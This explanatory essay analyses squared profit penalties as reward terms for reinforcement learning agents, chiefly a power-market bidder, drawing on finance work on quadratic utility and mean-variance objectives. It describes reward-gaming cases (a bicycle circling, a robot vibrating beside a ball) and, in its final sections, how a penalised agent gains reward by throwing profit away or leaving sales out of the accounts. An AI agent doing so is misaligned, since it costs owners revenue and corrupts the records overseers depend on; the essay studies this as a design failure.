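# Squared profit penalties in reinforcement learning and how they can fail to control agents

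## Rewards, risk and the squared profit penalty

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. If the reward is simply profit, training does not discourage gambles that have a good average profit. Some designers hope to make the agent's behaviour steadier by subtracting a squared profit penalty from the reward, in proportion to the square of the profit the agent has just made. *MARS-DA* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents a recent example, an agent that bids in power markets.

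### An agent that sells electricity

A program that sells a power plant's output might receive hourly updates on the current price, forecast demand and the condition of the plant. Each hour, it chooses how much output to sell in advance at a known price and how much to leave for the spot market, where the price is uncertain. The program is the agent, and the information it receives is the state. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action in each state.

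Each hour is one step: the agent acts, and a number comes back as the reward. Here the reward is the hour's profit in dollars. A complete run of steps, say the 24 hours of one day, is an episode. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and designers often discount the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, a dollar that arrives 24 hours from now counts for about 79 cents. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end.

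A training algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Its target is the expected return, the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng explain in *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the designer has to specify the reward function, even though the agent does not know it in advance, and that a wrong choice can lead to unwanted behaviour.

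### Why average profit leaves risk out

The same policy earns different returns on different days because prices differ. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) therefore treats the return as a random variable with a distribution of possible values. The standard objective uses only the mean of that distribution.

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies (the dollar figures in these examples are invented). The steady policy earns $10 every hour. The jackpot policy has a 90% chance of losing $10 each hour and a 10% chance of earning $200. Its mean profit is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 200 = $11 an hour. Training on average profit therefore favours the jackpot policy by $1 an hour, although that policy usually loses money. Economists call this attitude risk-neutral because the spread of outcomes around the mean doesn't affect the choice.

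The second moment is the average of squared profit, which for the jackpot policy is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40,000 = 4,090. The variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean, and it equals the second moment minus the square of the mean, or 4,090 − 121 = 3,969. Its square root, the standard deviation, is $63. The steady policy has a variance of zero because its profit never varies, but its second moment is 100. A steady $20 an hour would also have a variance of zero, but its second moment would be 400. The second moment therefore increases with the size of a profit even when the profit carries no risk.

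It is not obvious whether the designer should object to the jackpot policy. If the hours are independent and the odds stay at one in ten, luck largely evens out over a year. Over 8,760 hours the policy averages $96,360, and a rough calculation gives it about a 93% chance of earning more than the certain $87,600. Over a single day, it loses money about 29% of the time. Buffet and colleagues recommend penalising variability when a policy will run only a few times, because the average is then a poor guide. They also recommend it in hazardous settings, where a good policy has to avoid certain states altogether. Rare gains are a further concern because nobody knows their odds very well. If the $200 hour comes one time in twenty instead of one in ten, the jackpot policy's mean falls from $11 an hour to 50 cents.

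In some processes luck never evens out, however long the agent runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a game in which an agent starts with 100 and stakes a fraction of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%. Staking everything maximises expected return, raising average wealth by 5% a toss. After two such tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25, but three of them are below the starting 100. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) reports a simulation of this game over 1,000 tosses in which all ten agents finished with almost nothing. The average still grows because a tiny share of possible runs become enormously rich. Policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, did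 better than staking everything but still ended below their starting wealth.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that can take a quick route worth 90 points, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot, or a safe route worth 80. The quick route looks better because it averages about 89 points per trip, but much of the trouble here comes from averaging over one trip at a time. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total, without discounting. An agent trained on long enough episodes would therefore have reason to choose the safe route even with no risk term in its reward. Some apparent recklessness thus results from the episode length the designer chose.

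Selling electricity by the hour is not much like either case, because one hour's profit does not usually scale with earlier profits. The coin game shows that an average can be far from a typical result, but not that a power-market agent trained on average profit would go broke.

### The penalty

The remedy replaces profit x with a shaped reward, the reward on which the agent actually trains:

r(x) = ax − bx²

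Both a and b are positive numbers that the designer picks. The first term pays for profit and the second charges for its square. The idea grew out of attempts to penalise variance, although on average the second term charges for the second moment. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Profit x | Penalty bx² | Shaped reward r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −$10 | 1 | −11 |
| $10 | 1 | 9 |
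| $50 | 25 | 25 |
| $100 | 100 | 0 |
| $200 | 400 | −200 |

The reward rises with profit x, but its slope, a − 2bx, shrinks to zero at x = a/(2b). Beyond this peak profit, which is $50 in the table, more profit lowers the reward.

A curve of this shape is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes above the curve. Concavity produces risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same mean. For example, a certain $20 earns a reward of 16, while a coin flip between nothing and $40 earns 0 or 24, which averages 12. The gap of 4 equals b times the variance of the gamble, 0.01 × 400. A sure profit of about $13.94 would score the same as the flip, so an agent that maximised this reward would give up as much as about $6 of average profit to avoid the uncertainty.

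Trade-offs like that one are a useful check on a reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding the level of risk at which a reward function rates a safe and a risky option equally, then comparing it with the level people accept.

The penalty reverses the ranking of the two electricity policies. The steady policy now scores 9 an hour, while the jackpot policy scores 11 − 0.01 × 4,090 = −29.9.

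The designer hopes that an agent trained on r(x) will give up strategies whose average profit depends on rare, very large gains, and learn to earn smaller, reliable profits instead. Chen and colleagues similarly describe the aim as discouraging "jackpot-seeking".

### Why the penalty is not reward shaping in the strict sense

Chen and colleagues call their version "Risk-Adjusted Reward Shaping". Reward shaping originally meant only adding smaller rewards along the way to guide an agent, because in many tasks the true reward comes so seldom that the agent hardly learns from it. The added rewards are meant to speed up learning without changing the task.

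Adding rewards sometimes changes which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a bicycle has to reach a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point with every move. A designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In a real experiment from 1998, a simulated bicycle rewarded for heading towards its goal similarly learned to ride in circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

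The standard cure comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and makes the extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ equal to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential works like height on a hill. Moving up earns points and moving down takes them back, so a round trip gains nothing. On the bicycle's track, a move forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4, for a total of −2, the same as before shaping.

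The general proof starts from the discounted sum of the extra rewards over an episode of N steps. Each intermediate potential appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot affect the starting state s₀, so the second term shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The first term could matter, because the agent may influence where the episode ends. Designers remove it by setting the potential to zero at the end, a condition that Forbes and colleagues trace to work from 2017. Whichever policy was best without the shaping is then still best with it.

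Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling rewards by a positive linear transformation, any other change may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a change does not spoil every task, but there is no general guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) later extended the analysis to characterise the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

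An example shows that the squared penalty is outside the protected class. Suppose that in one hour the agent can make either $40 or $90, and that both choices lead to the same state in the next hour. A potential-based addition depends only on the two states, so it adds the same number to both rewards and $90 remains the better choice. The penalty with a = 1 and b = 0.01 subtracts 16 from the first reward and 81 from the second. This leaves rewards of 24 and 9, so the best action is now the one that earns $40.

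No choice of Φ can reproduce the penalty even if the state includes the running total of profit, which makes the two choices lead to different states. Without discounting, potential-based additions over a stretch of hours depend only on the states at the start and end. Earning $10 and then $10 leads to the same total as earning $20 and then nothing, but the penalties add up to 2 for the first sequence and 4 for the second.

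A designer who dislikes the jackpot policy wants the best policy to change, which a potential-based addition could never achieve, so the penalty's falling outside that class is not a fault in itself. But the penalty is then part of the goal, and a badly chosen b changes the best policy, whereas a badly chosen potential can slow training but leaves the best policy the same. If b in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the reward would peak at a profit of $5 instead of $50, and the steady $10 an hour would earn a reward of zero, the same as making no profit at all. More training would only bring the agent closer to the wrong target. Knox and colleagues warn that such a mistake can even look like progress, because a shaping term may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. They advise designers to define the true reward separately from any shaping and to report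 results on both.

Judging a squared profit penalty therefore requires knowing which outcomes score highest under the formula as written, what policy training produces from it over many steps with an imperfect algorithm, and whether either matches what the designer meant by avoiding risky gains.

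## How a penalty on variance became a penalty on squared profit

The squared profit penalty comes from finance, where it began as a stand-in for a penalty on variance. The two differ by the square of the average profit. This difference hardly mattered in the trading problems for which researchers brought the squared penalty into reinforcement learning, because the average profit per step was small, but it matters a good deal for an agent that earns a steady profit.

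### Quadratic utility and the mean-variance objective

Economists describe an investor's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth. They assume the investor chooses whatever gives the highest average utility. Quadratic utility is one of the simplest functions that describe a risk-averse investor. The reward r(x) = ax − bx² is a quadratic utility with one step's profit in place of wealth.

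If profit has mean m and variance V, its second moment is V + m², so

average of r(x) = am − bm² − bV

An investor with quadratic utility therefore needs to know only the mean and variance of each option. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 uses the same two numbers. The investor first finds the portfolio with the lowest variance for each level of average return, then picks one of those portfolios. A mean-variance objective replaces these two steps with a single score, m − λV, where λ sets how heavily to penalize variance.

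*Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization* (Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) describes two cases in which maximising average utility leads to one of Markowitz's portfolios. Either utility is quadratic, or returns follow a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for several assets at once. *Machine Learning for Trading* (Ritter, 2017) extends the second case to elliptical distributions, some of which have fatter tails than the bell curve. With such returns, for any increasing utility function, there is some λ at which the mean-variance objective picks the same policy. But elliptical distributions are symmetric around their mean and a jackpot policy's profits are lopsided, so looking only at mean and variance is justified for jackpots only if utility is at least roughly quadratic.

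The usual defence of quadratic utility is that any smooth utility function is approximately quadratic for small changes in wealth. For example, if x is profit as a fraction of wealth, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2 when x is small. Kato and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which the best portfolios under several other utility functions were almost mean-variance efficient, and a 1983 critique that called for higher moments as well. The approximation is very inaccurate for very large gains, which the squared profit penalty is supposed to handle, because the logarithm keeps rising while x − x²/2 peaks at x = 1 and then falls.

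Even when utility is quadratic, the two scores trade mean against variance at different rates. Under the squared-profit score with a = 1 and b = 0.01, an extra dollar of average profit offsets about 100 units of variance when the mean is near zero, 50 when it is $25, and 10 when it is $45. Under the mean-variance score m − 0.01V, an extra dollar offsets 100 units at every level of profit.

### A reward for every step

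An investor's utility depends on final wealth, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step. Ritter converts the utility into a reward for each step in three stages.

First, he assumes that returns follow one of the distributions for which mean and variance are enough. The goal becomes to maximise E[w_T] − (κ/2)V[w_T], where w_T is wealth at the end, E stands for the mean, V for the variance, and κ for the investor's aversion to risk. Second, he assumes that the change in wealth in one period, δw, is independent of the changes in other periods. The variance of the total is then the sum of the variances, and the objective splits into one piece per period. Third, he looks for a reward whose average equals each piece, and finds

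δw − (κ/2)(δw − μ)²

where μ is an estimate of the average change in wealth per period.

Ritter points out that this reward is slightly circular. It contains μ, the average change in wealth, which depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the reward. He proposes setting μ to zero, "at least initially", which leaves δw − (κ/2)(δw)². In the notation of r(x), a = 1 and b = κ/2, so the reward peaks at a profit of 1/κ. Once training has settled down, the designer can start estimating μ from the agent's average profit.

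Setting μ to zero overstates the variance, but Ritter expects the error to be small unless the strategy has a very high Sharpe ratio, the mean profit divided by its standard deviation. If S is the Sharpe ratio for a single step, the second moment is (1 + S²) times the variance. An annual Sharpe ratio of 2, which most traders would consider high, corresponds to a daily ratio of about 0.126, so the overstatement is about 1.6%. The effect on a trader who can scale a position freely is also mild, because the squared penalty divides the best position by that same factor, 1 + S².

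Ritter tested the idea on a simulated stock whose price tends to drift back to $50. The agent knew nothing about the price process or the trading costs, and trained for 10 million steps on the plain squared reward with κ = 0.0001, which put the reward's peak at a profit of $10,000 a period. A typical one-period price shock was worth about $5,000 on the largest holding the rules allowed, so the penalty was large enough to matter. Over 5,000 new periods the agent made roughly $3 million, or about $600 a period, far below the peak. Ritter reports a much higher Sharpe ratio than with κ = 0, which is training on profit alone. The test was easy, since a price that reliably returns to $50 offers profit at almost no risk, but it showed that the shortcut can work without any later correction for the mean.

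### Hedging, where a good result is close to zero

Kolm and Ritter (2019), in *Dynamic Replication and Hedging*, applied the same reward to an agent that holds a call option, the right to buy a stock at a fixed price. The option's value rises and falls with the stock price. The agent can cancel most of those swings by selling some of the stock and adjusting the amount as the price moves, but every adjustment costs money, so it has to balance trading costs against the swings that remain.

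To justify dropping μ, they call δw − (κ/2)(δw)² "approximately" the right reward and cite Ritter's earlier paper, but give no separate argument. An argument does follow from their setting. If the logarithm of the stock price follows a random walk, the hedged position has no expected gain from price movements, so its average change in wealth is minus the trading cost. Without trading costs, a perfect hedge would earn exactly zero at every step, so the second moment and the variance would be the same.

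Leaving μ out probably makes little difference in the experiment. With κ = 0.1, the reward peaks at a profit of $10 a step. An unhedged option on 100 shares would typically gain or lose about $22 a step at the start, for an average penalty of about 25. If trading costs averaged $2 a step, leaving μ out would add only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the penalty. This small error would also be harmless, because it slightly increases the penalty for high trading costs and there is no steady profit for it to discourage.

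In 10,000 test simulations with high trading costs, the agent spent far less on trading than the textbook hedge, with no statistically significant difference in the volatility of total profit. But the textbook hedge ignores trading costs, so this comparison gives little evidence about whether an agent trained with μ in its reward would have done even better.

A year later, Du, Jin and colleagues (2020) gave a clearer reason for the shortcut in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Option Replication and Hedging*. They argue that μ is often negligible in trading problems with short time steps. If price changes are independent, the mean and variance of profit both shrink in proportion to the length of the step, so the square of the mean shrinks faster than the variance. Cutting an hourly step to five minutes makes the squared mean 12 times smaller relative to the variance. A footnote refers readers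 to Ritter's 2017 paper for a method that avoids the approximation. Ritter's general formula does, but his worked example relies on it.

Vittori, Trapletti and Restelli (2020), who worked on the same problem, warn in *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared term only approximates variance and could lead training to suboptimal policies. They instead chose an algorithm that penalises deviations from the mean. They also note that an ideal hedge earns as close to zero as possible, and their objection is weakest in that case.

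### When steady profit counts as risk

Unlike an option hedger, a power plant with a good contract can expect a steady profit, such as the $10 an hour in the earlier example. That profit has no variance but a second moment of 100, so a variance penalty would subtract nothing, while a squared penalty would subtract 100b. A coin flip between winning and losing $10 also has a second moment of 100, so the squared penalty subtracts as much from a certain gain of $10 as from a gamble with an average profit of zero.

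The table compares the two scores with both coefficients set at 0.01.

| Hourly profit | Mean | Variance | Second moment | Mean − 0.01 × variance | Mean − 0.01 × second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| −$10 or $10, equal odds | 0 | 100 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| $30 or $50, equal odds | 40 | 100 | 1,700 | 39 | 23 |
| $70 for certain | 70 | 0 | 4,900 | 70 | 21 |

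In the last two rows, a certain $70 scores lower under the squared penalty than the flip between $30 and $50, even though it pays more and carries no risk. The score peaks at $50 here, so when the average profit is above $50, the penalty rewards earning less.

Most plants are neither perfectly steady nor much like a hedge. A plant that averages $100 of profit an hour with a standard deviation of $20 has a variance of 400 and a second moment of 10,400. About 96% of its squared penalty comes from its average profit, and only 4% comes from variance. Its hourly Sharpe ratio is 5, so Ritter's exception for very high Sharpe ratios would apply.

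### Putting the mean back

Ritter suggested re-estimating μ during training, but each new estimate changes the reward function, which standard algorithms assume is fixed. It therefore isn't obvious that re-estimating μ improves the policy. In *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021) presented a way to handle this problem and proved that the procedure does not make the policy worse.

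Their objective is the average reward per step minus λ times the per-step reward variance. With x for the reward, this is

E[x] − λE[x²] + λ(E[x])²

The first two terms are ordinary averages, so an algorithm can give the agent x − λx² at each step. The last term is the square of an average, which no fixed reward for individual steps can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues replace it using an identity. For any numbers m and y,

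2my − y² = m² − (m − y)²

The right-hand side is never more than m², and it equals m² when y = m. The square of the mean is therefore the largest value that 2my − y² can take as y varies. Putting this into the objective, with m = E[x], gives

E[x − λx² + 2λxy] − λy²

to be maximised over both the policy and y. With y held fixed, the last term is a constant, and the rest is the average of an ordinary reward:

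x − λx² + 2λxy

The method then alternates between setting y to the average reward per step under the current policy and training the policy on the corrected reward with y fixed. Neither step can lower the objective if carried out exactly, so the policy never gets worse by the mean-variance standard. Zhang and colleagues tested the neural network version on simulated robots. In that version, y is the average of recent rewards, and each round makes only one small update to the policy.

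Setting y to zero gives the plain squared penalty, x − λx². For any other fixed y, the corrected reward differs from Ritter's formula only by the constant λy², when λ = κ/2 and y = μ. In a task of fixed length, this constant does not change how policies rank. The new part is the proof that updating the mean and retraining can alternate without either step undoing the other's progress.

The correction also moves the peak. The corrected reward equals (1 + 2λy)x − λx², which is highest at x = y + 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.01, the peak is always $50 above the agent's current average profit, whereas under the plain penalty it stays at $50. In the earlier choice between a certain $40 and a certain $90, the scores are 24 and 9 when y = 0, so the agent learns to take the $40. Its average profit is then $40, and with y = 40 the scores become 56 and 81, so the agent switches to the $90 and keeps choosing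 it.

Starting from y = 0 can still cause trouble. Suppose the agent can earn either nothing or $120 with certainty. The $120 scores 120 − 144 = −24, so the agent chooses to earn nothing, its average stays at zero, and y never changes. If the agent began by choosing each option half the time, y would start at 60, the $120 would score 120, and training would find the better policy. The guarantee of steady improvement therefore doesn't ensure that training reaches the best policy, and Ritter's plan of starting with μ = 0 and correcting later could get stuck in the same way.

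### Maximising quadratic utility on purpose

All of this treats the missing mean as an error to keep small or put right. Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment*, another version of the paper on quadratic utility, take the opposite view. They leave the mean out deliberately and train the agent to maximise the average of

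αG − ½βG²

where G is the return of a whole episode. The peak is at G = α/β.

Their main reason for omitting the squared mean is computational. Training algorithms estimate from sample runs how a small change in the policy would change the objective. For the squared mean, that estimate involves a product of two averages, and an unbiased estimate of the product needs two independent sets of runs. This is the double sampling problem, and it has made it hard to train methods that penalise variance directly. The averages of G and G² can each be estimated from a single set of runs. Kato and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their method "simply omits" the squared mean. They reply that the omission is useful because the easier problem can still lead to a policy that is efficient in Markowitz's sense.

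A policy is mean-variance efficient if no other policy offers a higher mean without more variance, or a lower variance without a lower mean. The proof that their method finds such a policy starts by rewriting average utility as

−½β(E[G] − α/β)² + α²/(2β) − ½βV(G)

The middle term is constant. The last term lowers the score as variance rises, and the first lowers it as the mean moves away from α/β. As long as the means are below α/β, a policy with a higher mean or lower variance than another, and no worse on the other measure, always scores better.

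The same expression shows that the agent minimises its average squared distance from a target return of α/β. This goal suits an investor who needs a certain amount and has little use for more. If a company wants as much profit as it can safely get, the goal suits it only if the target is out of reach.

Kato and colleagues give a weaker and a stronger version of the condition on the peak. They first require only that the best-scoring policy have a mean no higher than α/β. Later they assume that no available policy has a mean above α/β, and warn that otherwise the mean will drift towards the target and the method cannot find efficient policies. The weaker version does not guarantee an efficient policy. In the choice between a certain $40 and a certain $90 with the peak at $50, the $40 scores best and is below the peak, but it is inefficient because the $90 is higher and equally free of risk.

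This also undermines the practical check they suggest, of whether the trained agent's average return stays below α/β, because the agent that settles for $40 would pass. A better check is to train a second agent with no penalty and see whether its average return stays below the peak, since that average roughly indicates the highest mean available.

The distinction matters in the paper's own simulated investment problem, where an agent chose between a safe asset and a riskier one that locked up its money and sometimes defaulted. Without a penalty, the agent's return averaged 6.73, with a variance of 32.6. With the target at 10, the mean fell by 5% and the variance by 4%. With the target at 6, the mean fell by 39%, to 4.11, and the variance by 25%. A target of 6 is below the 6.73 that the agent could reach without a penalty, so the proof of efficiency does not cover that run, even though its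 average return passes the suggested check. The policy may still be efficient.

The method still gave more efficient portfolios than two earlier variance-based methods in almost all of the simulated settings. Its best setting also had the highest ratio of return to risk on each of three standard sets of stock portfolios, tested on monthly data from 2000 to 2020. Kato and colleagues suggest that the rival methods did worse because their optimisation is more complicated. These results are good evidence that the squared objective is easier to train, but they don't show that the second moment is a better measure of risk.

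They also define a per-step version, αr − βr² for each reward r, which has the same form as the squared profit penalty. Efficiency again depends on where average profits lie relative to the peak. More profit always means more reward only if every individual profit lies below the peak, and efficiency does not require this stricter condition. In the 2021 version, Kato and colleagues say that the stricter condition affects only how to interpret the utility function, since the best policy for a given α and β is the same either way. The interpretation matters to a designer choosing a reward, because a policy can be mean-variance efficient even though some of its largest gains earn less reward than smaller ones.

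## Which outcomes the penalty makes an agent prefer

Efficiency in Markowitz's sense is a property of whole policies. It leaves open which particular profits and gambles a penalised agent will choose, and one example reward is enough to work that out:

r(x) = x − 0.005x²

Here x is an hour's profit in dollars. The reward peaks at 50 when the profit is $100 and falls back to zero at $200. A gamble's score is its average reward.

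The penalty works in the case designers usually have in mind. A guaranteed $40 scores 40 − 8 = 32. A gamble with a 10% chance of $500 and a 90% chance of nothing has a higher average profit of $50, but winning gives a reward of 500 − 1,250 = −750. The gamble scores −75 on average, so the agent takes the $40.

The agent turns down the jackpot whatever the odds, because the penalty on $500 is larger than the profit. Raising the chance of winning to 50% lowers the score to −375, and a guaranteed $500 scores −750.

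### A target profit

The reason is that the agent has a target for each hour's profit, just as the agent of Kato and colleagues has one for the return of a whole episode. For any a and b,

ax − bx² = a²/(4b) − b(x − a/(2b))²

Multiplying out the last term gives bx² − ax + a²/(4b), and subtracting that from a²/(4b) leaves ax − bx². The first term on the right is a constant that no action can change, and a/(2b) is the peak profit. With the numbers used here,

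r(x) = 50 − 0.005(x − 100)²

The target is therefore $100, and overshooting costs as much as falling short.

| Profit | Distance from $100 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −$50 | 150 | −62.5 |
| $40 | 60 | 32 |
| $100 | 0 | 50 |
| $160 | 60 | 32 |
| $250 | 150 | −62.5 |

A fixed target makes the agent's choices depend on bookkeeping. Suppose the agent can earn a certain $90 or a certain $130. It takes the $90, which is closer to the target. If the accounts then include a new rent charge of $30 an hour for the plant, whatever the agent does, the options become $60 and $100, and the agent switches to the second. An agent trained on plain profit would take the larger amount both times. Kato and colleagues point out that if the shift is known, it is simple to correct for it by moving the target by the same amount.

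### Growing caution below the peak

The standard measure of risk aversion comes from Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a paper of 1964 that a finance handbook reprinted in 2013. Absolute risk aversion is −r″(x)/r′(x), the curvature of the utility function relative to its slope. The slope of ax − bx² is a − 2bx and its second derivative is −2b, so

absolute risk aversion = 2b/(a − 2bx) = 1/(peak profit − x)

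In the example, this is 0.01 at a profit of $0, 0.02 at $50 and 0.1 at $90, and it grows without limit as profit approaches $100.

The measure translates into money. The risk premium is the average profit someone would give up to be rid of a gamble, and for a small gamble it is roughly half the variance times absolute risk aversion. Take a coin flip that adds or removes $5. An agent that otherwise expects to make nothing would pay about 12 cents to avoid the flip. At an expected profit of $50 it would pay 25 cents, at $90 it would pay $1.18, and at $99 it would pay $4.10. (These are exact values, because the approximation fails close to the peak.)

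Economists have long criticized quadratic utility for this property. *A Note on the Implications of Quadratic Utility for Portfolio Theory* (1974) recounts that Pratt and Kenneth Arrow showed that someone with such a utility function takes less risk as wealth increases, "which contradicts everyday experience". A rich investor would put less money into shares than a poor one with the same utility function. The note says the shortcomings of quadratic utility were so well known that one might expect economists to have dropped it by then.

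The objection needs some translation for a bidding agent, because x is one hour's profit and not the owner's wealth. Suppose the agent has already locked in a profit of L dollars through advance sales. It can also sell extra units on the spot market, where each unit adds $1 on average with a standard deviation of $3, and all units gain or lose together. The number of units that gives the highest score is

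(100 − L) × 1/(1² + 3²) = (100 − L)/10

With nothing locked in, the agent sells 10 extra units. With $50 locked in it sells 5, with $90 it sells 1, and with $100 it sells none. The spot trade is equally good in all four cases. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025) describe the same pattern in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* for an investor who trades continuously and holds risky assets in proportion to the gap between gains so far and the peak. They compare it to portfolio insurance, which cuts risk as losses approach a floor, but here the limit is a ceiling on gains.

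That might suit an operator with a debt payment of $100 an hour, but most operators would want the agent to take a good trade as readily when it has already made $90 that hour as when it has made nothing. The problem is less severe than for Pratt and Arrow's investor in one respect, because the profit count resets to zero each hour and so the agent doesn't become permanently cautious as its owner gets richer.

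### Above the peak

If the agent has $150 locked in, the formula for the spot trade gives −5 units. If it could, the agent would take the losing side of the trade, which would lower its average profit by $5 and add a standard deviation of $15. Its score would rise from 37.5 to 38.75.

Even when profits are certain, $160 scores no better than $40, and an agent that could stay idle would rather earn nothing than $250.

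An agent facing high profits may also prefer a gamble to a certain profit larger than the gamble's average, as in the earlier comparison of a certain $70 with a flip between $30 and $50. Here an even chance of $80 or $160 averages $120. Its two rewards are 48 and 32, so its average reward is 40, compared with 37.5 for a certain $150. In the target form of the reward, moving the average from $150 to $120 reduces its squared distance from the target by 2,100, while the gamble adds a variance of only 1,600.

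A guaranteed $120 would score 48, well above the gamble, so the agent does not prefer risk for its own sake. It accepts risk only to lower its average profit when it has no safer way to earn less.

### Giving money away

The simplest way for an agent to earn less is to throw profit away. An agent that has made $160 can raise its reward from 32 to 50 by losing $60, and one that has made $250 can raise it from −62.5 to 50 by losing $150. An electricity seller could do this by selling below the market price, buying power it doesn't need or running the plant inefficiently. If the reward depends on a profit figure that the agent can influence, the agent could instead keep the profit and lower the figure, for example by leaving a sale out of the accounts. The agent gets the same reward either way, but the owner loses money in the first case and has false accounts in the second.

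Whether a trained agent does either depends on which actions it can take and whether it happens to try them during training. For example, a bidding agent with no access to the accounts can still bid too low.

The penalty also deters an agent less from gambling on large profits if the agent can discard profit. By discarding everything above $100, it can treat a 10% chance of $500 as a 10% chance of $100, which raises the gamble's expected score from −75 to 5. The agent still prefers a certain $40, which scores 32. But if the chance of winning is 70%, the gamble's expected score is 35, so the agent takes it and discards $400 each time it wins. Its reward effectively rises to 50 at a profit of $100 and stays there for larger profits.

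Researchers in finance have studied this incentive in mean-variance investors. Černý and his co-authors open with two investments, each with three equally likely payoffs. A pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2, and B pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. B never pays less than A and sometimes pays twice as much, yet A has the higher Sharpe ratio, 0.811 against 0.802. If the holder of B gives away 0.9 whenever it pays 2.4, B's Sharpe ratio rises to 0.816, which is higher than A's.

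The Sharpe ratio matters for the squared penalty because an agent that can choose the size of its trade will rank trades by it. If one unit of a trade has average profit m and second moment s, then k units score km − 0.005k²s. The best size is k = 100m/s, and the score there is 50m²/s. With S for the Sharpe ratio, this equals 50S²/(1 + S²), which rises with S whenever the average profit is positive. The three options then come out as follows under r(x):

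| Investment | Sharpe ratio | Best size | Profits at that size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.811 | 79.4 | −$24, $48, $95 | 19.8 |
| B | 0.802 | 43.5 | −$13, $26, $104 | 19.6 |
| B, giving away 0.9 of the top payoff | 0.816 | 66.7 | −$20, $40, $100 | 20.0 |

The table also shows that, as a side effect, an agent that can discard profit buys 50% more of B, so its worst loss grows from $13 to $20. In the best case it makes $160 and discards $60.

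*Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (Černý, 2019) shows that giving money away helps exactly when the best plan without giveaways can end above the peak. Giving money away therefore improves B's best plan, which reaches $104, but not A's, which reaches only $95. It is best to give away everything above some cap. In this example, Černý's formula puts the cap at 1.5, which corresponds to giving away 0.9, as the later paper does.

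Cui and Li (2010), in *Better than Dynamic Mean-Variance Policy in Market with ALL Risky Assets*, had already found the effect in plans that run over several periods. They showed that once an investor's wealth passes a certain threshold, the investor can withdraw cash and still finish with the same mean and variance as under the original plan. A second withdrawal rule lowers the variance and keeps the same mean if the withdrawn cash is counted. They linked the effect to how the best mean-variance plan can change partway through. Černý showed that this link is accidental, because the effect also occurs with plain quadratic utility, where the best plan at the start remains the best. Making the objective consistent over time therefore doesn't solve the problem for an agent trained on a squared profit penalty.

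An investor who withdraws cash still owns it, whereas a plant owner whose agent sells power too cheaply loses that revenue for good. *ε-Monotone Fourier Methods for Optimal Stochastic Control in Finance* (2017) puts the investor's surplus into a risk-free asset but leaves it out of the final mean and variance. This is closer to concealing profit than to wasting it, and it is harmless when the investor does it knowingly.

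The incentive to give money away also requires that profits can overshoot the target. According to Černý, giving money away cannot help in a standard model where prices move continuously and investors can trade at every moment. An investor in such a market can stop taking risk once their profit reaches the target. A seller that commits itself for an hour before learning the price cannot stop in time, and one price spike can take its profit far past the target.

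### Jackpots and disasters get the same score

The average of r(x) depends only on a gamble's mean and variance, so a rare large gain can score the same as a rare large loss. For example, suppose one gamble pays $500 with a 2% chance and nothing otherwise, while another loses $480 with a 2% chance and pays $20 otherwise. Both have a mean of $10 and a variance of 4,900, and both score −15. The second gamble is the first one reflected around its mean. Reflecting any gamble with a rare large gain in this way produces one with a rare large loss and the same score, because reflection doesn't change the mean or variance.

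The reward distinguishes a single large gain from a single large loss. Winning $500 gives a reward of −750, while losing $480 gives −1,632. But the gamble with the $480 loss also brings in $20 in ordinary hours, which exactly makes up the difference over many hours.

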